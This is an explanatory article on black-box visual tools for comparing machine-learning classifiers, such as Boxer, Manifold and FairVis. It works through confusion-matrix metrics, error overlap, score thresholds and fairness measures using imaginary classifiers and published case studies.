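# Black-box visual tools for comparing machine-learning classifiers: what they are for and how well they work

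## How classifiers can be compared from their inputs and outputs

A classifier is a trained machine-learning model that assigns a label to an input, such as "normal" or "abnormal" to a medical scan. Developers usually have several to compare, because they have trained them with different methods or settings or want to know whether a new version improves on the old one. Black-box visual tools are interactive programs for making this comparison. They draw charts and tables from the inputs, the correct labels and each classifier's predicted labels, without using information about how the classifiers work internally. Many of the founding tools date from 2009 to 2020.

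An instance is one item of input, such as a person's record, an image or a document. Developers hold some instances back from training as a test set, because a classifier's results on the instances it learned from are a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. Each test instance has a label that the developers treat as correct, and these labels together are the ground truth. They can contain errors. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, describe this problem in the prisons of Catalonia, where a classifier estimates whether a released prisoner will reoffend. A former prisoner who returns to prison has not always committed a new crime, because courts are slow and the new sentence may be for an offence that came before the first term. Whoever writes the labels has to work through a complex set of legal rules and sometimes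 makes mistakes.

### The confusion matrix and its metrics

When there are two labels, "positive" for what the classifier is meant to find (such as a disease or a loan default) and "negative" for everything else, each prediction has four possible outcomes. A confusion matrix counts how many predictions had each outcome.

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
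| Truly negative | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

More labels make a bigger table, with a row and a column for each. An aggregate metric reduces the table to a single number. Four are in common use:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all predictions that are right;
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of positive predictions that are right;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true positives in the data that the classifier finds;
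- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are.

Take two imaginary classifiers, A and B, and a test set of 1,000 instances, 200 of them positive.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 150 | 110 |
| False negatives | 50 | 90 |
| False positives | 50 | 10 |
| True negatives | 750 | 790 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
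| Precision | 75% | 92% |
| Recall | 75% | 55% |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Classifiers A and B are both right 900 times in 1,000. A finds three quarters of the positives and raises 50 false alarms, while B finds just over half and raises 10. Which is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In *The What-If Tool*, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) give cancer screening as a case where a false alarm may be preferable to a miss. Their tool, developed at Google, lets the user enter a ratio for how serious one kind of mistake is relative to the other.

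Accuracy is most misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Of the 1,881 people who left Catalan prisons in 2019, 29% reoffended, so a classifier that predicted nobody would reoffend would have been right about 71% of the time. RisCanvi, the system in use there, was 71.5% accurate. Singh and Castillo compared it with their own policy, which gives each person the lowest risk score that any of 78 models assigns, and found almost the same accuracy, 71.2%. But the two made very different errors. RisCanvi missed 84.3% of the people who reoffended and the new policy missed only 31.1%, but the new policy wrongly marked 27.8% of non-reoffenders as risks, compared with 5.2% for RisCanvi.

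### Equal accuracy, different errors

A confusion matrix counts errors without identifying them. To find out whether A and B fail on the same instances, one has to line up their predictions instance by instance. Suppose that doing so gives this:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| A wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Classifiers A and B are both wrong on 40 instances, each is wrong alone on another 60, and both are right on 840. The two accuracies don't determine the number of shared errors, because each classifier makes 100 errors and the overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 100. The two confusion matrices lower the maximum to 60, since A and B can share at most 50 false negatives and 10 false positives, but they don't determine the exact number either.

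Now suppose 100 of the instances belong to a recognisable group, such as applicants under 25, and A makes 30 errors there while B makes 5.

| | Group of 100 | Other 900 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by A | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Errors by B | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Accuracy of A | 70% | 92.2% | 90% |
| Accuracy of B | 95% | 89.4% | 90% |

A is slightly better on everybody else, and that is enough to bring the totals level. For a young applicant the choice between two "equally accurate" classifiers is a choice between a 30% and a 5% chance of a wrong answer. (Once the group counts are known, A and B can share at most 75 errors, 5 inside the group and 70 outside it, so knowledge about subsets also limits the possible overlap.)

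The 40 shared errors are easier to judge when compared with the number expected by chance. If A and B erred independently, they would share about 10 errors, a tenth of a tenth of the 1,000 test instances. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses this idea in a measure called error consistency. It starts from the share of instances on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong, here (840 + 40) / 1,000 = 0.88. Independent errors would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Error consistency is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. It would be 1 if A and B made identical errors and −0.11 if they shared none.

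Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to sixteen standard image-recognition networks. The networks made very similar errors regardless of architecture, but their consistency with human observers was close to zero on two of three kinds of altered image. The measure works best for comparing classifiers of similar accuracy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that the measure's full range is available only when the two accuracies are equal. A classifier with 90% accuracy and one with 60% cannot score above about 0.29, even if the less accurate one makes every error the other makes.

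With more than two labels, classifiers can also be wrong in different ways on the same instance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 71 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected from random choice. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, so checking one strong model's answers against another's may be less useful than it seems.

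Classifiers with statistically indistinguishable accuracy can still disagree on many inputs. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models on medical images, in sets of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. In the main experiments, which used 1,000 of the models, statistical tests found only two whose accuracy differed from that of the best model in their set. Yet the share of images on which models in a set disagreed ranged from 1.2% in a set trained on blood cells to 50% in one trained on breast ultrasounds. The 50% figure is high partly because an image counted if even one of the 50 models differed from the rest. The tests' failure to separate the models also partly reflects small amounts of data, since the measured accuracies in one ultrasound set differed by up to 16%.

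Singh and Castillo present their 78 models as a counterexample. Two of them picked at random gave the same prediction for the same person 91% of the time, because their errors largely overlapped. But all 78 agreed on only about 70% of people. By this stricter count, the prediction depended on the model for some 30% of people, which is well inside the range for the medical images. The two papers differ more in tone than in their numbers. The consequences can be serious for people whose predictions differ between models. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) mentions a borrower whose loan one model denies and another, equally accurate, would grant.

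### Black-box methods among the alternatives

Gleicher, Barve and colleagues (2020), in *Boxer*, divide the ways to understand a classifier roughly into four. The first is to use transparent models, such as short lists of rules or linear formulas with few terms, which a person can read directly. The second is to explain single predictions, for instance by identifying the features that most influenced a decision. The third is to inspect the internals of a complex model, typically the layers of a neural network, with tools made for that type of model. The fourth is to use black-box methods, which rely only on pairs of inputs and outputs. These approaches overlap, since some explanations of single predictions also need only inputs and outputs.

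A black-box tool uses only a classifier's inputs and outputs, so it can compare a neural network with a decision tree, or with a commercial product whose makers keep its workings secret. Wexler and colleagues built theirs this way because access to internals is not always possible, and because a tool that doesn't need it applies to almost any model. The drawback is that outputs reveal little about how a classifier works. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that work differently but always return the same result. Similarly, two classifiers that make identical errors may still work differently, although different errors do show that the classifiers differ.

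### Stored results and live queries

Some black-box tools only read existing predictions. Others can also send new inputs to the classifier and display the resulting predictions. This difference matters more to users than most differences in chart design because it determines which questions they can answer with the tool.

Boxer, Gleicher and colleagues' system, is a stored-results tool. It loads the instances, their correct labels and one prediction per classifier for each instance. These data are enough for every calculation about A and B above: confusion matrices, metrics, shared errors and accuracy within any group that the data can define. Stored results are also enough when nobody can run the classifier any more, or when one of the parties is human. Geirhos and colleagues compared their networks with people who had labelled the images in an earlier experiment, using only the recorded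 answers. Boxer's *Overall Introduction* describes a companion system, CBoxer, for classifiers that output a continuous score.

A tool that can query the classifier also lets users experiment on single instances. Wexler and colleagues demonstrate such a tool on census records, using a neural network that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. For one person with a capital gain of $3,411, the network gave a score of 0.336, a "no". When the user changed the capital gain to $20,000, the score rose to 0.991, a clear "yes". The tool can also find the most similar person in the dataset who received the opposite prediction, which takes no new query because the tool already has that prediction. The nearest such person had a capital gain of zero. This result was puzzling on its own, and because the person also differed in age and working hours, the comparison could not isolate the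 cause. Explaining it required new predictions across the whole range of capital gains. These showed that the network had learned to associate small gains with low income and large gains with high income, while a gain of zero was not a clear sign of either.

The same program can work from stored predictions or query a live model, depending on what the user connects. According to the What-If Tool's *Getting Started in Notebooks*, a user may load predictions that a model made offline, but the tool then disables functions such as partial dependence plots, which show how a prediction changes as one feature varies. Microsoft's *Use the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio* also lists functions that require a running computer behind the dashboard, including similar plots for single instances and the generation of new what-if examples. The list also includes redrawing the error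 map for a new subset of the data, which in principle needs computing power but no new predictions.

Stored results can include changed inputs if someone plans the changes in advance. Gleicher and colleagues took a classifier that assigns early modern plays to genres, shifted one linguistic feature at a time slightly up and down, ran all the altered data through the classifier and loaded the output into Boxer. Shifting one of the features left the accuracy about the same but changed which plays the classifier got right. Users of a stored-results tool cannot immediately follow up such a finding with a further change.

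### Five goals, four steps

People use these tools for five main purposes. To choose a model, they find out which candidate does best on the cases that matter for its intended use. To check fairness, they measure whether a classifier treats groups of people differently, for example by wrongly flagging one group more often. They look for wrong labels, starting with instances where classifiers contradict the ground-truth labels. They also look for combinations of features, such as youth together with a short credit history, that make a classifier fail or respond in a particular way. Finally, they test sensitivity by altering inputs slightly to see whether the predictions change.

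Developers have built specialised tools for several of these goals. Gleicher and colleagues took another route after noticing, in their work with practitioners, that varied tasks of this sort kept coming down to the same steps:

1. Pick a subset of the instances.
2. Pick a metric that suits the question.
3. Compare the classifiers on that subset by that metric.
4. Relate the result to the wider context and to the details of particular instances.

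Someone choosing between A and B might begin with the 60 instances that only A gets wrong. At least 25 of them must be in the under-25 group, because A makes 30 errors there and can share at most 5 with B. A bar chart of ages would therefore show that this group, a tenth of the test set, accounts for over 40% of the errors that only A makes. The user then compares A and B on the under-25s, using a metric such as recall if misses are the main concern, and checks the result against the figures for the whole test set. They also open individual records to look for a reason, which may suggest another subset to examine in the same way.

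This user started from a disagreement between classifiers, as Panavas, Crnovrsanin and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models*. The usual practice is to score each model against the ground truth and then compare the scores. They recommend matching the models' predictions with each other first and bringing in the ground truth afterwards. In their example, three models that detect cars in images all have an average precision of 0.5, but one consistently finds the fronts of cars and the other two find the backs. A table of scores would not show this difference.

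Practitioners do seem to make such comparisons. In a case study with *VibE* (2025), a tool for analysing the errors of computer-vision models, every participant compared subgroup metrics with those for the whole dataset, and participants also compared subgroups with one another. In their existing work, however, four of the practitioners simply reported the numbers for the subgroups where a model did badly.

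In the fourth step, the user also has to check whether a difference is real. A gap of 25 percentage points on 100 instances, as between A and B, is about five times its standard error and unlikely to be luck. With 12 errors against 8, the gap would be smaller than one standard error. A user who looks through dozens of subsets will also find some large gaps by chance. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports an example from clinical data. In that study, 5.7% of patient subgroups showed a gap between a random forest and a logistic regression, and with five candidate models, 42.4% showed a gap between at least one pair. When the researchers ranked the subgroups by vulnerability on two separate parts of the data, the rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.032). They advise treating such a ranking as a list of candidates for validation.

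## Worked cases: choosing and tuning a model

Most of the evidence for general-purpose comparison tools comes from worked cases, in which a tool's developers, or people working with them, analyse a dataset and describe what they found. They are usually trying to choose one classifier from several candidates or improve one that does badly. They can only compare the subsets that the tool's design lets them select.

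### From confusion matrices to pairs of models

A confusion matrix has four cells for two labels but 10,201 for 101 labels, more than most people could make sense of as numbers. *EnsembleMatrix* (Talbot, Lee and colleagues, 2009) draws each matrix as a heat map, with colour showing the counts. It also reorders the rows and columns so that labels the classifier often confuses sit next to each other and form visible blocks. The tool is meant for combining classifiers rather than picking one, so it shows small heat maps of the individual classifiers beside a large one for the combination the user is building.

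The user combines classifiers by setting a weight for each one. Each classifier scores every possible label, the program adds up the weighted scores, and the label with the highest total becomes the prediction. The user can also split the labels into two groups and weight the classifiers differently within each. The user cannot later correct an instance that lands in the wrong group.

Five people from a software company tried this with eight existing classifiers for Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories. After 10 to 30 minutes of building, their combinations averaged 87.8% accuracy on images they had not worked with, and the lowest score was 86.5%. The best single classifiers reached about 65%, a majority vote 72%, and the best published combination 87.82%. This is better evidence than most worked cases provide, because the participants had not built the tool and a bad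 combination could be detected by testing it on unseen images. One participant had split the labels so often that his combination fit the training images better than the test images.

A computer could have done much of this work, though. Talbot and colleagues later reached 87.3% with weights alone, which a computer can search for. Several participants asked why the task wasn't automated, and the researchers agreed that parts of it could be. The reordering also caused problems because the program ordered each matrix separately. The same position in two heat maps could stand for different labels, and some participants compared them without noticing.

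A confusion matrix leaves out how confident the classifier was and what the instances were like. *Visual Methods for Analyzing Probabilistic Classification Data* (Alsallakh, Hanbury and colleagues, 2014) presented a "confusion wheel" that adds the confidence scores. It places the labels around a circle and draws bands between those the classifier confuses. Each label has a histogram of scores, coloured by whether the predictions were right. A linked view ranks the features by how well they separate, for example, correct predictions from wrong ones. ModelTracker, a 2015 tool for two-label classifiers, positions each instance by its score and colours it by correctness, so confident errors stand out at the ends of the scale.

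Both tools mainly help people examine one classifier. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold*, observed that the wheel gave little support for comparing several models and that nobody knew how well ModelTracker would do so. Their own tool, developed at Uber, compares models two at a time. It draws a small scatterplot for each pair of models and each label, with one point per instance. The horizontal position gives the first model's confidence and the vertical position the second's. A point goes to the right of the centre, or above it, if the model in question predicted this label, and to the left or below if it predicted some other label. For the label "Lovecraft", the four quarters of the plot have these meanings:

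| | First model predicts another author | First model predicts Lovecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Second model predicts Lovecraft | disagreement | agreement |
| Second model predicts another author | agreement that it is not Lovecraft | disagreement |

Each point is a passage, coloured blue if Lovecraft wrote it and red if not. A blue point at the upper left is a passage that the second model correctly attributed to him and the first did not.

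In a demonstration by Zhang and colleagues, a data scientist trained 12 classifiers to tell whether passages from horror stories were by Edgar Allan Poe, Mary Shelley or H. P. Lovecraft. Comparing all 66 pairs of models for each author took 198 scatterplots, so she filtered the display to show one model against the rest. The two best models, a neural network and a much simpler naive Bayes classifier based on word counts, had almost the same log loss (0.479 and 0.489), a measure that penalises confident mistakes (lower is better). The scatterplots showed that each did better than the other on a similar number of passages, which suggested combining them. Three other models did worse than naive Bayes on most passages and would have added little to the combination.

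She then selected the passages that the neural network had confidently misattributed to Lovecraft but naive Bayes had classified correctly. Most were by Poe. The most frequent word in them was "old", which Lovecraft also used often, so she considered removing the word or giving it less weight. That was a reasonable guess, but the case ends without a retrained model to test it.

A second case, on demand for rental bikes, does include a retrained model, although it predicts a number rather than a label. The user compared hours when the two best models both overestimated demand with hours when both underestimated it. Time of day, temperature and wind speed differed most between the two groups. With new features based on these differences, the error fell from 0.357 to 0.341. The final model also combined earlier ones, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the scatterplots.

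Zhang and colleagues also proposed scoring how well two models complement each other by subtracting the number of agreements from the number of disagreements and dividing by the total. The imaginary classifiers A and B, which were each wrong on 100 of 1,000 instances and gave different answers on 120, would score (120 − 880) / 1,000 = −0.76. A classifier that chose between the two labels by tossing a coin would score about 0 against either of them and so look like a much better partner. Because the score ignores which model is right, a user would also have to look at the colours of the points.

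Ten practitioners at Uber who had used Manifold on company problems liked the pairwise view. Two found the negative half of the scale confusing at first, since a confidence can't be negative. Some of the ten had helped develop the tool, so their approval is weak evidence of its value to others.

Theissler, Vollert and colleagues (2020), in *ML-ModelExplorer*, returned to confusion matrices alone, partly because people may not want to upload their data to an online tool. Their program ranks models by their average recall across the labels and by how evenly that recall is spread. It rescales both figures to the best and worst candidates, so adding one very bad model can change the order of the others. Users can then look at the errors on each label or subtract one model's matrix from another's to see where each is stronger. A demonstration compared ten neural networks that read handwritten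 digits and differed in filter size (the size of the image patch each filter covers) and stride (the step by which the filter moves across the image). Filter sizes 7, 8 and 9 gave the best results, while size 6 was very uneven across digits.

Because it uses so little data, ML-ModelExplorer cannot show whether two classifiers fail on the same instances. *ConfusionVis* (Theissler, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) uses only confusion matrices. *ModelWise*, by contrast, includes disagreements between classifiers on the same instances, and *MLCvis* supports detailed comparison of classifiers that can give one instance several labels.

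### How Boxer selects and compares subsets

Gleicher and colleagues built Boxer around a single element they call a box, which represents a subset of the instances. Each bar in a bar chart and each cell in a confusion matrix is a box. Its height or colour shows the size of the subset, and clicking it selects those instances, in cyan with a left click or magenta with a right click. Every other box then shows stripes in the two colours to indicate how many of its instances belong to each selection.

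To compare A and B, the user left-clicks the part of A's bar that represents its errors and right-clicks the same part of B's. A small diagram then shows that 40 instances are in both selections, 60 are only among A's errors and 60 are only among B's. Clicking on the overlap selects the 40 shared errors (the intersection). The user can also select the 60 errors that only A makes (the difference) or all 160 instances on which at least one classifier fails (the union). If a histogram of ages is open, stripes in the bar for people under 25 show how many of the selected errors fall in that group.

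Users can feed the result of one operation into the next, so they can build complicated subsets in small steps. A history list describes earlier selections in words, and users can click one to restore it. Gleicher and colleagues settled on two selections because users cannot compare anything with only one, while three or more would clutter the charts and use up colours.

Boxer has two views that directly show agreement between classifiers. The Cumulative Accuracy view counts how many classifiers got each instance right and draws a bar for each possible count. For A and B there would be three bars: 40 instances that neither got right, 120 that one did, and 840 that both did. With a dozen candidates, the bar for "none" contains the instances that every model got wrong, perhaps because they are unusual, lack necessary information or are mislabeled.

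The Pairwise Consensus view is a grid with a row and a column for each classifier. Each cell counts the instances to which two classifiers gave the same label. One half of the grid counts correct agreements (840 for A and B) and the other half counts wrong ones (40). Combining two classifiers that often agree on wrong labels brings little improvement. When there are more than two labels, two classifiers can also give different wrong labels to the same instance, which the grid does not count as agreement.

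Users may need both views. Suppose each pair among three classifiers shares 40 errors. The grid looks the same whether all three pairs share the same 40 instances or each pair shares a separate set, but the "none" bar would contain 40 instances in the first case and 0 in the second.

The remaining views are mostly familiar charts: histograms of any feature, a confusion matrix for each classifier, tables of metrics, a chart of performance within the two selections, and a list of individual instances. Gleicher and colleagues also tried other views but removed them after finding them of little use in practice.

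### Films, mushrooms and old books

In the simplest case, analysts used 27 features of each film to predict whether its rating was low, medium or high. The data covered 5,044 films from IMDb. The analysts set aside a quarter of the films for a final check. From the rest, they drew a test sample of 200 films per rating, then trained several classifiers on the films that were left, but none was accurate enough.

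The Cumulative Accuracy view showed many films that every classifier got right and many that every classifier got wrong. The analysts selected the two groups in different colours and opened a histogram of the true ratings. All the films that every classifier got wrong had high ratings. A histogram of the training data showed few such films, which probably explained the errors. The analysts trained a new classifier that allowed for the imbalance, and Boxer showed that it did better, although its errors were still skewed in the same direction. They reported no result for the quarter of the films they had set aside.

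In the mushroom case, the analysts started with a classifier that identifies poisonous mushrooms partly by colour. They wanted one that could do without this feature and tried two ways of filling in the missing colours. The simple version gave every mushroom the most common colour, and the "smart" version used a decision tree to guess each mushroom's colour from its other features. They tested the classifiers on 2,000 mushrooms chosen at random from 8,124. Both new versions did worse than the original on every metric. The smart version beat the simple one on every metric except recall, which is important here because a missed case could lead someone to eat a poisonous mushroom.

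To find out what had gone wrong, the analysts intersected the set of mushrooms that the original classifier got right with the set that the smart version got wrong. Most of the mushrooms in the intersection were white, but the decision tree had not filled in white for any of them. Gleicher and colleagues concluded that the wrong colours "likely" caused the wrong predictions.

The caution is justified because the analysts looked only at mushrooms that the smart version had misclassified. If the decision tree also gave the wrong colour to white mushrooms that the smart version classified correctly, the explanation would be weaker. The analysts could have tested it directly by running the smart version with the true colours and loading the results into Boxer to see whether its answers changed.

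In another case, analysts ruled out document length as the cause of a classifier's errors. The classifiers used the frequency of 500 common words to predict whether a document was written after 1642, when the English Civil War began. The best classifier made most of its errors on documents written close to that year. The analysts suspected length because the period produced many short texts, such as legal decrees. They intersected the shortest documents with those from the years around 1642 and found that the classifier did better on the short ones. Gleicher and colleagues also used Boxer to look for unequal treatment in predictions of reoffending and to test how a classifier of plays responds to small changes.

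Gleicher and colleagues used Boxer with up to twelve classifiers and twelve labels, several dozen features and tens of thousands of instances, but it became sluggish at that size because the web browser does all the calculations. The charts themselves can handle larger datasets, since a bar can represent a hundred instances or a million. A few important errors among a million instances would make a bar too thin to see, so Boxer marks such bars with a dot large enough to click on. More classifiers and labels are harder to fit because every bar and cell has to shrink.

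Boxer treats each feature separately and does not suggest which to examine, so a user with 50 features must guess or go through them all. Gleicher and colleagues also acknowledge that users have to know which combinations of views and selections are possible and useful. They planned ready-made layouts for particular questions and a guide that would suggest next steps. Their project page provides an online version with the datasets from the papers and layouts that match the published cases, so readers can repeat the analyses.

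### Worked cases as evidence

The mushroom case shows that a person can use Boxer to trace a group of errors to a faulty feature with a few clicks. Like other worked cases, it doesn't show how often other users would find the fault, how long they would take, or whether they would do better with ordinary code.

Gleicher and colleagues concede that conventional tools can reveal skewed training data. In the film case, an analyst who printed the recall for each rating and counted the training films would probably have noticed the same problem within minutes. Boxer connects the failures to the data in one place, which may save time or lead people to check the data when they otherwise wouldn't. The case doesn't show whether Boxer has either benefit, because nobody tried the task without it.

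The people who publish worked cases also choose the data and know the tool well. Several of the datasets are standard ones that students and researchers have analysed for years. Boxer's cases come partly from student data scientists and from work with literary scholars who had their own questions, so they are not just staged demonstrations. But readers see only the searches that found something, not how many selections the analysts made without finding anything, so they cannot judge how easily chance could have produced the published finding.

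A case is more convincing when it includes a check that could have shown the analyst was wrong. The film analysis included a modest one, and the new classifier did better. The 1642 analysis is persuasive because the first explanation failed. The unseen images in the EnsembleMatrix case were a stricter check. The horror-story analysis had no such check, and the mushroom analysis nearly included one.

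Even a strict check on the resulting model does not show whether the tool was responsible for the result. Determining that requires comparing the tool's users with people who do the same task by other means. Gleicher and colleagues ran no controlled user study of Boxer, but the developers of Squares, *MLMC* (2025) and SetMLVis measured users' performance in controlled studies.

### Scores, thresholds and an "unsure" band

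Boxer originally handled only classifiers that output a label. Many two-label classifiers first produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and predict "positive" if it exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. *Trinary Tools for Continuously Valued Binary Classifiers* (Gleicher, Yu and Chen, 2022) extends Boxer to handle these scores. It divides the analysis into checking whether the scores are meaningful, setting thresholds and examining the results in detail.

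Scores are meaningful as probabilities if they are calibrated. Among patients who score about 0.8 for a disease, roughly 80% should have it. To check this, the tool groups patients by score, calculates the share of each group that has the disease and plots the shares against the scores. The points for a well-calibrated classifier lie close to the diagonal. An overconfident classifier gives extreme scores even when it is wrong.

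With calibrated scores, a user can set two thresholds instead of one. The classifier predicts "negative" below the lower threshold, "positive" above the upper one, and "unsure" in between, so that a doctor, for example, can order another test rather than rely on a doubtful prediction. Moving the thresholds further apart usually reduces errors but leaves more instances undecided.

If a classifier leaves 200 of 1,000 instances undecided and gets 760 of the other 800 right, its accuracy on the decided instances is 95%. This overstates its performance because it excludes the difficult instances. The tool therefore also draws a range, from 76% if every undecided instance counts as wrong to 96% if every one counts as right. Another view shows a dot for each combination of the two thresholds, with colour indicating performance and size indicating the share of instances decided. Settings that achieve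 high accuracy by leaving most instances undecided therefore appear as small dots.

The clearest case compares two classifiers that predict whether a person's income exceeds a certain level. On 1,500 test instances, logistic regression and naive Bayes both had an F1 of 0.783. Naive Bayes gave mostly extreme scores, even to many of the people it misclassified, whereas logistic regression's errors were mostly in the middle of the scale. When Gleicher and colleagues let each classifier leave about 20% of people undecided, the F1 of logistic regression rose above 0.9 and that of naive Bayes hardly changed. Logistic regression is therefore the better choice if someone can review the undecided cases.

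The same idea helped in choosing among three classifiers for heart disease, all about 87% accurate. The random forest had clearly worse recall, and the nearest-neighbour classifier gave very low scores to many patients who had the disease, so an unsure band would not have caught them. That left logistic regression. With about 20% of patients undecided, its errors were spread evenly between the sexes, but it left men undecided far more often than women, which a check of the errors alone would not have shown.

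Similar metrics can also hide the effect of a threshold. A random forest that graded wine had nearly the same accuracy and F1 at thresholds of 0.5, 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65, but the balance between false positives and false negatives changed considerably. Gleicher and colleagues examined this on the training data because they were choosing a setting and wanted to keep the test data for later. Random forests can fit their training data almost perfectly, so the balance could differ on new wines.

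Anyone who tries out thresholds on a test set also risks choosing one that suits only that set. The tool can hide a random part of the data until the user wants to check a finding, and it can create new test sets by drawing instances at random, with repeats, from the original. In a smaller version of the 1642 analysis, Gleicher and colleagues tuned random forests and logistic regressions on the test data, then compared them on ten sets created this way. The random forests did better on all ten. That makes the result less likely to be due to chance variation, but all ten sets came from the documents used for tuning, so documents kept out of the tuning would have provided a better check.

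The paper acknowledges that few people outside the development team had used the system and that its authors had not been able to confirm that it was useful to practitioners. It also describes the system's complexity as a significant drawback, since users must work out for themselves how to combine many views, often while their goals are changing.

### Choosing among many near-equal models

Boxer's charts suit about a dozen classifiers, but modern methods can produce hundreds that perform almost equally well. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set. *VAR* (Jin, 2025) represents each model as one dot. The user chooses a quantity for each axis, such as training accuracy and test accuracy, and another for the colour. One example shows 152 models in a single picture.

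VAR has two modes. The first colours only the dots. The second also colours the space between them by interpolating from nearby models, which makes broad patterns easier to see. Because those extra colours are estimates and may not correspond to a model, the first mode is safer for picking a particular one.

Jin tried VAR on decision trees trained with two public datasets, one on credit risk and one on reoffending. In both, some trees that looked good on the training data did noticeably worse on the test data. Some small trees did about as well on the test data as larger ones, which is useful for someone who wants a model that people can read. Colour in these charts showed how many leaves, or end points, each tree had, so the analysis used the models' structure and was not strictly black-box. If colour showed a performance metric instead, VAR would need only the models' results.

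A chart with one dot per model doesn't show which instances the models get wrong, so a sensible procedure would be to use VAR to narrow hundreds of models down to a handful and then compare their predictions in a tool such as Boxer.

When a user picks the best-scoring dot, that model's score is likely to overstate its true accuracy. If 152 models were all truly 70% accurate and made independent errors on a test set of 1,000 instances, the highest score would be expected to be almost 74%. Models in a Rashomon set usually share many errors, so the overestimate would be smaller in practice, but still present. Testing the chosen model on data that played no part in the choice avoids this bias.

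Five experts in visualisation and data analysis tried VAR after screening the models with their usual numerical methods. They praised its interactivity and the quick overview the colours gave. They complained about overlapping dots, and some wanted to see several heat maps side by side. Jin reports their comments, but not how long they took with either method or whether the models they chose with VAR were any better.

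## Worked cases: checking whether groups are treated unequally

A classifier with good overall results may still do badly for women or for one ethnic group. Users can check this by treating each group as a subset and comparing the subsets, as in the cases above. They also have to decide which measure should be equal across groups, and the usual choices conflict with one another.

### Five measures of fairness

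Four common fairness measures compare groups, using a separate confusion matrix for each group. The fifth compares individuals. With n for the number of people in a group, they require the following:

- statistical parity: the share of people who receive a positive prediction, (TP + FP) / n, is equal across groups;
- equal opportunity: recall, TP / (TP + FN), is equal across groups;
- equalised odds: recall is equal across groups, and so is the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), which is the share of truly negative people whom the classifier marks positive;
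- equal precision: TP / (TP + FP) is equal across groups;
- individual fairness: people who are alike in the respects that matter for the decision receive similar predictions.

Statistical parity needs no ground truth, so users can check it even where correct labels are missing or doubtful. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Analysis of Discrimination in Machine Learning*, note that it is widely used in legal practice, for example by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. But groups sometimes differ in ways that a good prediction should reflect, as men and women do in their risk of some diseases. For this reason, Ning, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *seeBias*, left statistical parity out of the main results of their fairness software.

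Users must also decide how large a difference to tolerate. A rule of thumb from US employment law is that one group's figure should be at least four fifths of another's. Ning and colleagues mark this range on their charts but warn against treating it as a definitive test.

The measures conflict when groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of truly positive people. Call the base rate p. A group of n people contains pn positives, and the classifier finds recall × pn of them. For each one it finds, it also raises (1 − precision) / precision false alarms on average. Dividing the false alarms by the (1 − p)n truly negative people gives:

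false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

The table applies this to two imaginary groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Truly positive people | 500 | 200 |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| Recall | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Precision | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 0.20 | 40 / 800 = 0.05 |
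| Share predicted positive | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The classifier satisfies equal opportunity and equal precision but violates equalised odds and statistical parity. A truly negative person in group 1 is four times as likely to be marked positive as one in group 2. Retraining cannot remove the conflict between these criteria, because when base rates differ, a classifier with equal precision and equal recall across groups must have different false positive rates, unless it produces no false positives or no true positives.

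A tool can calculate all these figures, but it cannot determine which should be equal across groups. That depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, as does the choice between classifiers A and B.

### Groups defined by several features

Unequal treatment can be hard to see when users examine one feature at a time. *FairVis* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were about 90% accurate overall and nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men, but accuracy on darker-skinned women was as low as 65%. Accuracy differed much less by sex alone or by skin colour alone.

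FairVis is a stored-results tool for finding such combinations. The user loads the data, the correct labels and one classifier's predictions, then ticks features such as race and sex. The tool creates a group for every combination of their values and draws a horizontal strip for each metric the user selects. Each strip has a short line for each group and a mark for the overall average. Pointing at a group highlights it on every strip, and the user can pin one group to compare its metrics and base rate with another's.

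With many features there are too many combinations to go through. FairVis therefore also suggests groups, in three steps:

1. A clustering algorithm, K-means, sorts people with similar features into K clusters. The user sets K.
2. The tool works out which features best describe each cluster. For each feature it calculates the entropy, −Σ q log q, where q is the share of the cluster with a particular value and the sum covers all values. Entropy is zero if everyone has the same value, so the features with the lowest entropy come first in the description.
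3. The tool calculates the metrics for each cluster, and the user sorts the clusters to put the worst ones first.

Once a user has found a suspicious group, FairVis can look for similar ones. For clusters, it compares two groups by adding up the differences between their distributions across all features. For groups that the user has defined exactly, it changes one or two of the values that define the group and looks for surprising changes in performance.

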